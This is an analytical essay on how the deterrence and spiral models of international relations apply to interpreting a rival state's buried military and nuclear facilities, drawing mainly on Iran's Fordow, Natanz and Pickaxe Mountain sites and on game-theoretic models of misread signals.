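# Deterrence and spiral readings of a rival's buried facilities

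## What burial does and the two models used to read it

The deterrence reading and the spiral reading are two ways to interpret a rival state's decision to put sensitive facilities underground. On the deterrence reading, the state digs to protect aggressive plans, and its rivals should use threats, sanctions, sabotage or strikes to make it stop. On the spiral reading, the state digs because others have threatened it, and further threats give it more reason to dig. Both readings derive from two models that the American political scientist Robert Jervis set out in 1976. Disputes between the readings have mostly concerned missile bases, command bunkers and nuclear plants, and now extend to data centres that train and run advanced AI.

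An observer usually starts from satellite images. In November 2026, Lair (2026) used commercial images in *A New UGF Near Isfahan* to describe a new underground facility (UGF) in a mountain in central Iran. Construction had begun in January and continued through a war, and the site would have five tunnel entrances. The colour of the excavated rock suggested that the diggers had tried the western face, met bad ground and given up. The images did not establish the facility's purpose. Lair guessed that it was a missile base for the Revolutionary Guards, because the entrances resemble those at other Iranian bases, but wanted to see the garages and missile checkout buildings that such bases have above ground before saying so with more confidence. The Institute for Science and International Security looked at the same mountain and concluded that a nuclear purpose "cannot be ruled out", as Cook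 (2026) reported in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*.

Burying a facility protects it but also hides its purpose, so an observer trying to explain the burial has less evidence to work with. More imagery does not always help. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, examined six years of radar and optical images of Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex 2 kilometres from Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) still left three possible uses open: a workshop for assembling centrifuges, an enrichment plant, or a site for work on a nuclear weapon itself.

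### What rock protects and what it leaves exposed

Burial here means placing a facility in a tunnel or under deep earth, rock or concrete so that it survives attack. It is one form of hardening, which covers any physical measure that makes a facility harder to destroy. An ordinary bomb explodes at the surface and loses much of its energy to the air. A penetrating bomb has a heavy steel case and a delayed fuse. Its weight and speed drive it deep into the ground before it explodes. The largest conventional one, the American GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator, weighs 30,000 pounds (about 13.6 tonnes), including a 5,000-pound warhead. Only the B-2 bomber carries it in operations. According to CSIS, it can reportedly reach a depth of 60 metres.

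That figure depends heavily on the material overhead. In *The Challenges Involved in Military Strikes Against Iran's Nuclear Programme*, a 2025 analysis for the Royal United Services Institute in London, Dolzikova and Bronk point out that a weapon that can penetrate tens of metres of packed earth or sand may get through only a few metres of ordinary concrete, and less of reinforced concrete. Aircraft can make up some of the difference by dropping several bombs on one point, each starting from the hole the last one left. Dolzikova and Bronk expected even the GBU-57 to need repeated hits against sites 80 to 100 metres deep, their estimate for both Pickaxe Mountain and Fordow, Iran's enrichment plant inside another mountain. They put the main enrichment hall at Natanz at roughly 8 metres. The tunnels Lair described could be 150 metres deep, or 200 if they turn towards the centre of the mountain.

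These depths are all estimates, and some are rough. Analysts often infer depth from the volume of excavated rock, but a tunnel that slopes down produces as much rubble as a level one. Figures for buried sites in general are older and inconsistent. The main public study is the National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005). The National Academies, which published it, estimated that hundreds of strategic facilities lie under the equivalent of 20 to 100 metres of concrete, while a news release on the study, *Many Deaths Still Expected With Earth-Penetrating Nuclear Weapons* (2005), gave 250 metres as the typical depth of most underground facilities. On either figure, a large share of them lie deeper than one GBU-57 can reach. The study concluded that only nuclear weapons could threaten many of the more important facilities, but the GBU-57 had not yet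 entered service.

Depth protects the main chamber, but the people and machines inside still need air, electricity and a way in, and each of these requires a hole in the rock or a line that an attacker can cut. The American attack on Fordow in June 2025 went through such holes. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, described it in a briefing that the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) published as *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Gen. Dan Caine credits members* (2025). Bombers aimed six GBU-57s at each of two ventilation shafts, which Iran had capped with concrete a few days earlier. At each shaft, the first bomb removed the cap, the next four went down at more than 1,000 feet per second and exploded inside, and the sixth was a spare. Caine attributed most of the expected damage to blast and pressure travelling through the open tunnels. A hall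 some 20 metres beyond the bomb's reported reach was therefore still vulnerable, but planning the attack had taken two DTRA officers more than fifteen years of studying this one site.

Attackers without that knowledge can strike the entrances. The US Air Force calls this "functional defeat", which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Tunnel Complexes in Visor* explains as denying or disrupting the enemy's use of a bunker for some period, if not destroying it outright. At Isfahan in June 2025, American cruise missiles struck the tunnel entrances but not the chambers. However, the owner can reopen a collapsed entrance. Dolzikova and Bronk thought this work would begin almost immediately, so the attacker would have to strike repeatedly. Builders also adapt. The tunnel mouths at Pickaxe Mountain have a U-shaped bend, which stops a missile from flying straight in and weakens the shock wave, and many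 strategic sites have duplicate ventilation, power and communications.

Rock also hides the damage from a strike. After the June 2025 attacks, US estimates of the setback to Iran's programme ranged from a few months, in a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, to years, according to the defence secretary. The Pentagon later settled on one to two years. Croucher (2026) argues in *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt* that this uncertainty protects Iran better than the granite does, because no attacker can be sure it destroyed everything.

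### Why a centrifuge hall is ambiguous

Nuclear sites are harder to interpret because the same equipment can make reactor fuel and bomb material. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235, which readily sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest are the heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges to separate the heavier atoms from the lighter. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapons need about 90. Most of the separation happens early. Ignoring losses, a plant that starts with 1,000 atoms must remove about 825 heavy ones to reach 4 per cent, another 163 or so to reach 60 per cent, and only about 4 more to reach 90. *Why Iran's Pickaxe Mountain is a tough target for the US* (Babayani 2026) puts Iran's stock at some 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. This alarms Iran's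 rivals because so little separation remains, although Iran denies seeking a weapon. They fear breakout, a rapid move from a permitted or ambiguous capability to a decisive one. A photograph of the mountain cannot show whether there are centrifuges inside or what level of enrichment they are set to produce.

### The security dilemma

A state that buries its facilities only to be safe may still make its neighbours less safe. Scholars call this the security dilemma, which *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines as a situation in which much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less secure. A householder can bar the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states can seldom protect themselves without threatening others. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy also threatened any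 country with a coast, a merchant fleet or colonies, whatever Britain intended.

Burying a facility protects it but does not in itself give a state a way to attack others. Jervis discussed a close parallel, the argument of some American analysts around 1960 that both sides would gain if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles. A state that a surprise attack cannot disarm can wait rather than act on the first ambiguous sign of danger. But Jervis also noted that protecting one side reduces the other's power to coerce it, and that the protected state may use its safety as a shield for hostile acts. A buried facility therefore threatens others through what it shelters and through the leverage they lose. How serious the threat is depends on the contents, which the observer cannot see.

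The idea has limits, since some rivals are hostile because their aims conflict. Jervis came to stress these limits. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls his astonishment at a later article in which Jervis argued that the security dilemma had not caused the Cold War.

### The two models

Jervis compared the two views in chapter 3 of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), where he called them "deterrence" and "the spiral model". Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later introduced the name "deterrence model". He explains in his teaching notes, *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"*, that he uses it because Jervis's ideas about deterrence amount to a model.

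In Van Evera's summary, both models trace war to a government that expects its policy to improve a rival's behaviour and gets the reverse. They differ over which policy backfires. The deterrence model begins with a concession. The rival concludes that its threats extracted it, and makes new demands with new threats behind them. When the conceding state finally decides to stand firm, the rival may not believe it, and goes one step too far. In the spiral model the trouble starts with a punishment. The rival, angry or frightened, widens its aims or becomes readier to fight for them; the punishing state decides that the first dose was too mild and gives a larger one. Two states with only minor differences can reach war this way. (Van Evera keeps the term for conflicts that rest on such a mistake. In *Three Types of Spirals* Van Evera treats the pure security dilemma separately, since there a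 state may know perfectly well that its arms will alarm others and see no other way to be safe.)

Van Evera lists four possible situations for a government choosing between threats and inducements. Both may improve the rival's behaviour, both may make it worse, threats may improve it while inducements make it worse, or the reverse. If both work, the government can choose whichever takes fewer resources, and misreading the rival does little harm. If both do harm, reading the rival correctly won't make the policy succeed, though one course may be less bad than the other. The result depends on reading the rival correctly only when one works and the other does harm, which Van Evera thinks happens often.

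Trying one approach and switching if it fails is risky because starting with the wrong one makes the mistake harder to correct. If a government threatens a frightened rival, the rival becomes more hostile, and the government can easily take this as proof that it should have threatened harder. A government that makes concessions to an expansionist state, one with aims beyond its own safety, may find that its warnings have little credibility when it changes course.

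### Wants, fears and responses

The deterrence and spiral models both describe how a state reacts to the way others treat it, and neither deals with tunnels. To use either model to interpret burial, an observer has to decide what the digging shows about the state that does it. At this point, arguments over buried sites often treat three separate questions as one: what the rival wants, what it fears, and which response will work.

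In his briefing on Fordow, Caine inferred Iran's intent from the facility itself. He said the DTRA officers knew the site's purpose from the very first days because nobody puts a multilayered bunker with centrifuges in a mountain for a peaceful purpose. According to Schaub's *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (2009), earlier American estimates of Soviet intent similarly combined an analysis of capabilities with worst-case scenarios of what the Soviets could do with them. Caine may well have been right about Fordow, where there was other evidence, but the depth of the hall alone could not have established the site's purpose.

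Depth is fairly good evidence that the owner fears someone might attack, but a state with almost any aim can have that fear. A security-seeking state, which wants to keep what it has and arms mainly out of fear, will dig if its neighbours have bombed it. An expansionist state with a secret weapons programme has at least as much reason to dig, since it can expect a preventive strike, an attack meant to destroy the capability before it is ready. A state's fear also doesn't have to match the danger. Jervis noted that leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, citing Britain and France between the wars, which faced the same Germany but saw different degrees of threat.

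Knowing everything the rival wants and fears would still not settle how to respond. Van Evera advises using threats against a state that knows it is the aggressor, because such a state is testing whether anyone has noticed. He thinks concessions may be safer with an aggressor that believes it is the injured party. The rival's strength also matters, since a strong state is more likely to think its own threats won the concession. If the concession adds to the rival's power, as enriched uranium plainly would, the rival may later demand what it could not have taken before.

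When a site is buried, the owner's response also depends on the rock above it. Whatever the owner's motives, a strike can fail because the bombs don't penetrate deep enough, and the owner can learn from it how deep to build next time. Three months before the bombing of Fordow, Dolzikova and Bronk warned that after any attack Iran would have the expertise to rebuild and more incentive to do so deeper underground.

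## The deterrence reading, in which burial shows hostile aims

Officials who take burial as a sign of hostile aims often put the argument as a question. Hours after American bombers struck Fordow in June 2025, Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, asked "why would you bury things in a mountain, 300 feet under the ground?", according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2025). Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, had put a similar question to the United Nations in 2013: if Iran wanted only peaceful nuclear energy, why had it hidden enrichment plants underground? Rubio's interviewer wanted to know whether Iran's Supreme Leader had ordered a weapon. Rubio called that irrelevant, since Iran had everything it needed to build one. (He also pointed to the 60 per cent uranium and to Iran's missiles, so the mountain was only part of his case.)

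The question leaves most of the reasoning unstated. Written out, it runs roughly like this:

1. Burial is slow and expensive.
2. A state therefore pays for it only to protect something that others would want to destroy.
3. Once the site is safe, the state can go on to breakout or aggression without fearing a strike.
4. If others hesitate, the state will take them for weak and go further.
5. Others should therefore respond firmly, and early.

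### What the expense reveals

The expense of years of tunnelling is good evidence that a government values what it buries, but fear can justify that expense as well as ambition can. Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and between January 2010 and January 2012 assassins killed four Iranian scientists, as Ronen Bergman recounted in The New York Times' *Will Israel Attack Iran?* (2012). These attacks gave Iran reason to dig whether or not it wanted a bomb. Even Ehud Barak, then Israel's defence minister and a leading advocate of striking Iran, told Bergman that Iran had reasons for developing a bomb other than destroying Israel. Barak thought a bomb would keep the regime in power.

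The claim that safety frees the owner to act is stronger, provided the site serves a weapons programme. Barak also worried that a nuclear Iran could declare an attack on Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group it backs, to be an attack on Iran, leaving Israel less free to fight the group. But a deep enrichment hall protects only one stage of building a weapon. Shashank Joshi, in RUSI's *What is the zone of immunity?* (2012), estimated that once Iran had enriched enough uranium, it would need about another year to make a usable device, and longer to fit one to a missile. International inspectors were visiting the plants, sometimes at two hours' notice. Rivals would probably have had time to respond, and they could have attacked targets other than the hall.

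### Whether hesitation invites more

The claim that hesitation looks like weakness comes from the deterrence model, in which two governments misread each other. For example, one government lifts sanctions on a rival with a half-finished tunnel and expects gratitude, but the rival concludes that digging led to the relief. When the first government later threatens to strike, the rival wrongly assumes it is bluffing. Van Evera notes that the spiral model involves only one error, the punishing state's belief that punishment will improve its rival's behaviour. Anyone who explains a war by the deterrence model therefore has to show both that the rival read a concession as weakness and that it disbelieved the later warning.

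There is less evidence for such inferences than the model's popularity suggests. Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception* (1982), found that scholars knew little about whether leaders judge a rival's general resolve or only what it has at stake in each dispute. The Soviet Union harmed American interests after the American defeat in Vietnam, but it had done so before, and its growing power could also explain its later actions. A retreat may even make a state more likely to fight next time. In 1975 the United States was eager to use force to free the Mayaguez, a merchant ship that Cambodian forces had seized, to show that it would not abandon its other interests after leaving Indochina. A rival that understood this would expect more firmness after a retreat.

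Van Evera gives four conditions that favour firmness: the rival knows it is the aggressor, the rival is strong, granting its demands would add to its power, and its claims are illegitimate. Conceding illegitimate claims sets a wider precedent, though a rival that sincerely believes in them may react badly to a refusal.

A tunnel is poor evidence on most of these points. It does not show whether the owner regards itself as an aggressor or as a victim. It also does not settle whether the owner's claim is legitimate. Rubio accepted that any state may have a civil nuclear programme, but denied that this covered enriching to 60 per cent under a mountain. He was objecting to the enrichment and the concealment together, and the enrichment would matter just as much above ground. Burial bears more directly on strength, since a state that has protected its main assets is harder to coerce. An observer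 needs other evidence about the owner to conclude that firmness will work.

### The zone of immunity

The best-known argument for acting before a site is finished came from Israel around 2012. Barak coined the phrase "zone of immunity" for the point after which an attack could no longer stop Iran's nuclear programme. In November 2011 he told CNN that "probably three quarters" of a year remained, as The Forward's *Iran Only Year Away From Bomb* reported. Accounts differed on what would create the zone. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Barak: Intl community starts to accept zone of immunity*, it began when Iran had moved all the components it needed for a weapon too deep for Israeli bombs to reach. On CNN, Barak stressed duplicate facilities, more sites and hidden elements. Bergman's definition also included accumulated know-how, which bombs cannot destroy.

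The deadline depended on who was attacking. Bergman reported an Israeli estimate that the programme would be able to survive an Israeli attack in about nine months and an American one in fifteen. Leon Panetta, the US defence secretary, told Barak that Israel could give Iran only "a black eye", while the United States could "deliver the knockout punch", according to *Restraining an Ally* (2018), a study that draws on interviews with former officials from both countries. Israel's threshold was the stage at which Iran could break out quickly from sites that Israel could not destroy, while President Obama's was the breakout itself. Waiting for the breakout meant trusting the Americans to act, and Barak told Obama that no leader could commit in advance to what they would do in a year or two.

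The argument is partly right, because a state with smaller bombs does lose an option when its rival digs deep. But Joshi objected that nobody had said what an attack was supposed to achieve. If it had to end the programme for good, Iran was already immune, since General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought an Israeli attack would delay the programme but probably not destroy it. If a delay was enough, somebody had to say how long. Joshi also found almost no evidence that Iran was making Fordow any harder to destroy. Iran had added centrifuges and enriched uranium, which affected how fast it could break out but had little to do with how well the rock protected the site. The number of centrifuges installed at Fordow had doubled since May 2012, to 2,140, though Iran was not using the new ones. Iran had produced 189.4 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent,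 but it had converted or was converting more than half of this into reactor fuel, and the remaining 91 kilograms or so were too little for one bomb.

Joshi concluded that the phrase was mainly a rhetorical device, partly meant to persuade Israel's allies to tighten sanctions. *Restraining an Ally* partly supports that view. It describes a war scare that Netanyahu and Barak created to get harsher sanctions and a firmer American commitment to use force. Whether they were bluffing is less clear. In 2011 Tamir Pardo, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, received an order to be ready for a strike within fifteen days. He later admitted that he had never known whether the order was serious. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel abuzz over reports that attacks on Iran were planned, abandoned* (2015) reported that Barak described three occasions between 2010 and 2012 when plans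 to attack fell through.

The deadline was a poor forecast. Barak told Bergman in January 2012 that within about a year even the United States would be unable to cause a significant delay. American bombers attacked Fordow thirteen years later, and the Pentagon estimated the setback at one to two years. Iran had not built a weapon in the meantime. The argument has survived, and in September 2026 Rubio credited President Trump with stopping Iran from reaching a "line of immunity" (Curtis, 2026, *Marco Rubio Says President Trump Prevented Iran From Reaching a 'Line of Immunity'*).

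### Preventing an act and deterring it

The zone of immunity belongs with the deterrence reading, but it is an argument for a preventive strike rather than for deterrence. In Jervis's account, a state deters a rival by convincing it that the punishment for an act would outweigh the gain. A deterred rival can still act but chooses not to, whereas a preventive strike takes away its ability to act, whatever it has decided.

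A preventive strike has to reach the centrifuges, so every extra metre of rock makes it harder. A government that wants to deter breakout can instead threaten ports, oil terminals, army bases or the leadership, which are no safer when the centrifuges are buried. Burial may therefore end the chance of a preventive strike while barely affecting deterrence, which was roughly the difference between Barak's position and Obama's.

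Punishment and prevention also differ in timing. A state that threatens punishment can wait for evidence of an act, but a preventive strike has to come before the act, when there may be nothing to find. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, pointed out during the 2012 debate that an attack on zone-of-immunity grounds would hit a latent capability and not an actual weapons programme. Barak would presumably have replied that by the time the evidence arrived, Israel could no longer act on it. That is a serious answer if a strike is the only way to influence Iran, but a much weaker one if Iran's leaders can be deterred, and the depth of their tunnels does not show whether they can.

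### A deterrence game with a misread signal

Buried sites pose a problem for deterrence, because a threat to punish an act works only if whoever makes the threat can tell whether the act has happened. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, analyse this problem with a simple game. The attacker first either holds back (D, for dovish) or attacks (H, for hawkish). The defender sees a signal of that move, then either stays peaceful (D) or retaliates (H). In each cell below, the attacker's payoff comes first.

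| | Defender stays peaceful (D) | Defender retaliates (H) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker holds back (D) | 1, 1 | −z, g |
| Attacker attacks (H) | x, −l | 0, 0 |

Here x is greater than 1, g is less than 1, and z and l are positive. Against any fixed response, the attacker does better by attacking. It gets x rather than 1 if the defender does not retaliate, and 0 rather than −z if the defender does. The defender wants to match the attacker's move. If the defender always sees that move correctly, deterrence works, because an attack brings retaliation and a payoff of 0, while holding back brings peace and a payoff of 1.

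Suppose that an attack always looks like an attack, but that holding back also looks like an attack with probability π. Certain peace is no longer possible. If the attacker never attacked, the defender would dismiss every alarm as an error, which would make attacking safe. If the attacker always attacked, the defender would answer every alarm, and the attacker would do better to hold back. As long as misreading is rare enough that π(1 + z) is below 1, the two sides settle into a mixture in which the attacker attacks with some probability p and the defender answers an alarm with some probability r.

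After an alarm, the defender's belief that the attack is real is p / (p + (1 − p)π). Retaliation pays once that belief reaches (1 − g) / (1 − g + l). The attacker chooses p so that the belief sits exactly at this point, and the defender chooses r so that the attacker gains equally from either move. Solving for both gives:

p = π(1 − g) / (l + π(1 − g))

r = (x − 1) / (x − π(1 + z))

Both probabilities rise with π. With g = 0, l = 1, x = 2 and z = 1, if the defender misreads one peaceful move in ten, the attacker attacks about 9 per cent of the time and the defender answers 56 per cent of alarms. If the defender misreads three in ten, the figures are 23 and 71 per cent. More false alarms make each alarm weaker evidence of an attack, so the attacker can attack more often. They also make restraint less rewarding, because the attacker may suffer retaliation anyway, so the defender has to answer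 more alarms to keep restraint worthwhile.

For a buried site, attacking can represent using the hall to make a weapon, and holding back can represent keeping to permitted work. Rock raises π because restraint inside a mountain is hard to see. The game gives firmness some support, because a defender faces fewer attacks when it would lose more by letting one pass (a larger l). But the game also assumes everyone knows the attacker would attack if it could get away with it. That is already the deterrence reading's view of the rival, so the game cannot confirm it.

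When π = 1, the defender sees an attack whatever the attacker does, and always retaliates. The attacker then gains nothing from restraint and may as well attack. An observer who treats every deep tunnel as proof of a weapons programme comes close to this case.

Defenders sometimes try to avoid the problem by announcing a line that the rival must not cross. Acemoglu and Wolitzky report that such a tripwire can work between patient rivals who deal with each other repeatedly, if extreme signals are informative enough and both sides can see them. UN News' *At UN General Debate, Israeli leader calls for 'red line'* reported that Netanyahu proposed a red line at the United Nations in 2012, dividing bomb production into stages by level of enrichment. Inspectors published enrichment figures, so Iran and Israel could both tell which stage Iran had reached. The zone of immunity was a worse tripwire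 because it depended on Israel's private judgement of what its own bombs could do.

### When the rival expects an attack anyway

A severe and believable threat can still fail if the rival expects to be punished whether or not it gives way. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, argues that every coercive threat carries an implied promise not to punish a rival that complies. Making the threat more believable tends to make that promise less believable. Pauly thinks this helps explain why American threats have succeeded only 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on the estimate. When a reporter asked what Iran should learn from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a senior US official replied, "Take a number," without saying what Iran could do to avoid being next.

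The zone of immunity makes the promise especially hard to give. If the attacker must strike before the site is deep enough, it cannot offer to wait for a hostile act. The owner can postpone that deadline only by leaving the site easier to bomb. The promise is even harder to give when a second state might attack. In October 2011 Panetta asked Israel for early warning of any strike and Israel refused, so Washington could hardly have guaranteed that a concession to the United States would keep Israeli aircraft away. Pauly argues that threats can still work, because targets will accept some risk to avoid severe punishment. A coercer can help by showing that it controls its allies or by rewarding partial concessions separately.

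Jervis adds that governments trying to deter a rival usually imagine it is seeking a gain, when it may be trying to avoid a loss. Japan in 1941 and China in 1950 both went to war with a stronger United States because they expected their position to collapse if they did nothing. A state that expects to lose its nuclear programme anyway may likewise dig faster, or break out while it still can.

The owner of a buried site has one more reason to refuse demands. Pauly notes that concessions can reveal information that invites new threats. Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue similarly that a state that discloses its weapons becomes more vulnerable if war comes. Opening a tunnel to inspectors might prove that the work inside is peaceful, but it might also show an attacker where the ventilation shafts are.

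## The spiral reading, in which burial answers threats

A state that keeps inspectors out of a tunnel because it fears bombs can look just like a state with something to hide. On the spiral reading, two states can become enemies because of this resemblance, even if neither set out to harm the other.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose state A warns state B that it may bomb B's enrichment plant, which stands on open ground. A wants only to keep B from building a weapon. B's leaders believe the warning and move the centrifuges into a mountain.

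A's leaders then have to explain the tunnel. They know they would never attack a harmless neighbour, and they assume B's leaders know this too. They conclude that B would have nothing to fear if the plant were peaceful, so the digging must mean that it is not. This explanation leaves out A's own warning. The political scientist Charles Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, lists A's assumption as part of the deterrence model, in which the rival understands that the defender has no aggressive aims. An observer who starts from the deterrence reading is therefore especially likely to make A's mistake.

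Many people also explain behaviour by character when the situation would explain it better. *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College monograph (Abbe 2026), describes research in which a speaker was paid to argue for a position and American respondents still assumed that the speaker believed it. A government that digs under threat of bombing is in much the same position. Abbe reports that East Asian observers give more weight to circumstances.

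A now threatens B more sharply, and perhaps sabotages the machines or orders a heavier bomb. B's leaders make the same error in reverse. They assume A can see that the tunnel is only for protection, so they take the new threats as proof that A always meant to disarm them. They dig deeper and restrict inspections, and officials who want a weapon gain influence. Glaser points out that threats can shift the balance of power inside a rival government in this way even if nobody there changes their mind. A must then interpret the deeper tunnel and the reduced inspections.

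The spiral model applies only if fear changes how B behaves towards A. Deeper digging alone is not enough, because B could move its facilities another 50 metres deeper into the rock without becoming more hostile. Glaser notes that insecure states become less willing to compromise, use more confrontational tactics in a crisis and have stronger reasons to start a preventive war.

### Tragedy and error

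A and B both misjudged each other, but a spiral can also happen without any mistake. Van Evera thinks research on spirals stalled because Jervis never spelled out what they consist of, and distinguishes three types with different causes.

In a tragic spiral, which comes from the security dilemma alone, B digs although it knows that the tunnel will alarm A. A knows that B may only be frightened, but cannot count on it, and will lose the option of a strike once the tunnel is finished. Van Evera proposes no remedy for this type. Since neither side holds a false belief, better information about motives would not be enough, and a remedy would have to change the circumstances. B might limit the number of centrifuges in the mountain so that the hall could not support a quick breakout, and A might limit the weapons it would need to destroy the hall. Each would give up some protection against a rival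 that might cheat.

Other spirals begin when a government wrongly believes that threats make rivals comply. Political scientists call yielding to a threatening power bandwagoning and resisting it balancing. Van Evera names Kaiser Wilhelm II, the American air force general Curtis LeMay and Japan's wartime leader Hideki Tojo among the militarists who expected others to bandwagon. In these spirals, A means to hurt B but misjudges how B will respond. A bombs a shallow hall to persuade B to stop, B rebuilds under more rock, and A concludes that it dropped too few bombs. The remedy is to teach leaders that states balance more often than they bandwagon. Pauly reports low success rates for American threats, which fits this claim, although a threat can fail without making the target more hostile.

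In the remaining type, A misunderstands what B cares about and so injures B without meaning to. In 1950 American forces advanced towards the Yalu River, on the border between Korea and China, because Washington did not realise that China considered it vital to keep them away from the border. Van Evera gives several reasons for such mistakes. Governments often fail to see that they frighten others, and some believe a history that plays down their own past aggression. If A has forgotten an old raid on B's territory, or thinks of its bombers near B's border as routine, B's digging will look unprovoked to A. The remedy is to study B's interests and A's own record honestly.

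Contempt can produce a milder spiral. A may decide that people who hide in mountains are cowards and bully them further. Van Evera expects this kind of spiral to slow down or never start, because A knows that it is bullying and B's resistance soon disproves A's belief that B is cowardly. This spiral can also grow out of earlier concessions, and in that case the spiral and deterrence models overlap.

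Any of these spirals could produce the same tunnel, so A has to examine its own beliefs about threats and about its past conduct to choose a remedy.

### How one misread tunnel can start a feud

Acemoglu and Wolitzky use another game to show how a single misreading can set off lasting hostility. Each of two states is either normal or bad, and neither knows the other's type. A bad state is always hostile. A normal one wants peace but doesn't want to hold back while the other is hostile. It has the same payoffs as the defender in the deterrence game, including 1 for peace, g for being hostile to a state that holds back, and −l for holding back against a hostile one. Because g is less than 1, a normal state that is sure the other will hold back prefers to hold back too, unlike the attacker in that game.

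In the sequential version, one state moves first, and the other sees a signal of that move before replying. As before, only holding back can be misread, with probability π. In the loop, B could move first by burying a plant purely for protection. This counts as holding back, but A may misread it as preparation for a bomb.

Let μ be the probability that each state initially gives to the other being bad. If a normal B would hold back, then after a hostile-looking signal A's suspicion rises to

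μ / (μ + (1 − μ)π)

and A replies with hostility if this is above the defender's threshold in the deterrence game, (1 − g) / (1 − g + l). B knows that A may misread it. If A would meet a hostile signal with hostility, B is willing to hold back only while its own suspicion of A is below

1 − l / ((1 + l)(1 − π))

Suppose μ = 0.2, π = 0.1, g = 0.5 and l = 1. A turns hostile when its suspicion exceeds 33 per cent, and B stops holding back when its own suspicion reaches 44 per cent. Both start at 20 per cent, so B holds back. Nine times out of ten, A reads the tunnel correctly and there is peace. One time in ten, A misreads it, its suspicion jumps to 71 per cent, and it responds with a hostile act such as sabotage.

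(If the two states had to move at the same moment, neither would hold back above 33 per cent. Moving in turn helps when misreading is rare, because a state that opens with hostility can expect hostility in return.)

Now suppose the states play repeatedly and take turns to move first. Each cares only about the current round and sees only the other's opening moves. A still puts the chance that B is bad at 71 per cent, so it opens the second round with hostility. B does not know that A misread the tunnel. As far as B can tell, A could be bad, A could have misread B in the first round, or B could be misreading A now. Two normal states would have produced a hostile signal by this point with probability 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, so B's estimate that A is bad rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.19), or 57 per cent. That is above the 44 per cent threshold, so B opens the third round with hostility. A learns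 nothing from this, because by now even a normal B would be hostile. Both stay hostile in every later round, although both are normal and would prefer peace.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky attribute the permanent feud to misunderstanding, meaning that B does not know what A saw. If B knew that A had misread the tunnel, B would expect A to be hostile and would not think worse of A for it. B's suspicion would stay at 20 per cent, and B would hold back again on its next turn. There would then be a 90 per cent chance that A saw this correctly, which would end the feud. A government may therefore shorten a feud by openly calling a tunnel a bomb plant instead of keeping its assessment secret, provided the tunnel's owner believes the accusation is sincere and not a pretext.

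A feud can also end because the two sides lose track of how it began. In another version of the game, each generation of leaders knows how the other side last behaved but not what happened before. Over time, a single old mistake becomes a more likely explanation for the hostility. With the same numbers, a hostile signal leaves suspicion at 71 per cent in round one, 57 in round two, 48 in round three and 42 in round four. Because 42 is below 44, a normal state holds back in the fifth round regardless of what it last saw. This recurs every four rounds, though another misreading can restart the hostility. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this to Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought repeated civil wars from 1851. The war that began in 1948 led to a power-sharing agreement in 1957, which hard-line leaders negotiated even though neither side had softened its aims.

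Better intelligence does not make such feuds rare in the repeated game with short memories. If the states misread one peaceful act in a hundred instead of one in ten, a hostile signal becomes much more convincing, so they wait thirty rounds before the fresh start instead of four. The chance that something goes wrong between one fresh start and the next falls only from 34 to 26 per cent. By contrast, Andrew Kydd, whose earlier work formalised the spiral model, predicted that tragic spirals between security-seeking states would be a small share of conflicts, especially as information improved.

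Burial can also weaken the spiral. A state that buries its facilities lowers its l, the loss it suffers by holding back against a hostile rival. If B's l falls from 1 to 0.5, B can tolerate 63 per cent suspicion before it stops holding back. The 57 per cent it reached after A's first hostile opening is now below that threshold, so B holds back again and gives A another chance to read it correctly. But A's l may rise, because a hostile B would now be harder to stop, and a higher l makes A quicker to turn hostile.

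The permanent feud also depends on impatience. A patient state might accept a loss in one round to find out what kind of rival it faces. In Kydd's two-round game, a normal state that holds back in the first round can enjoy peace in the second if its rival turns out to be normal, and can protect itself if not. Peace can therefore be possible even when there is too much suspicion for peace in a single-round game. This makes reassurance more useful to governments that expect to deal with each other for a long time, though a half-finished tunnel gives A a reason to hurry.

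### Whether people read defence as attack

The game assumes that misreading happens by chance. The danger is greater if people tend to read a rival's defensive acts as hostile. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested for this tendency in parallel survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics, published in 2024. Abbe describes two conflict scenarios, one set in the South China Sea and one in Hawaii. In both countries, respondents saw their own side's actions as defensive and the other side's as offensive. Chinese respondents judged American intentions far more negatively than Americans judged Chinese intentions.

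Americans described their country's motives as defensive, while Chinese respondents saw them as offensive, so one public must be wrong. The experiment shows that such disagreements exist, as the spiral model requires, but it cannot show which public was wrong.

The experimenters also asked some respondents to think about the other side's perceptions first, much as Van Evera recommends for spirals that come from misunderstood interests. This increased Americans' support for answering de-escalation with de-escalation. Among Chinese respondents it reduced that support because, Abbe explains, they saw de-escalation as a sign of weakness. Someone who imagines how a hostile rival thinks may become more aware of its hostility. The remedy is therefore less reliable than it sounds, at least when it is a survey prompt rather than months of study.

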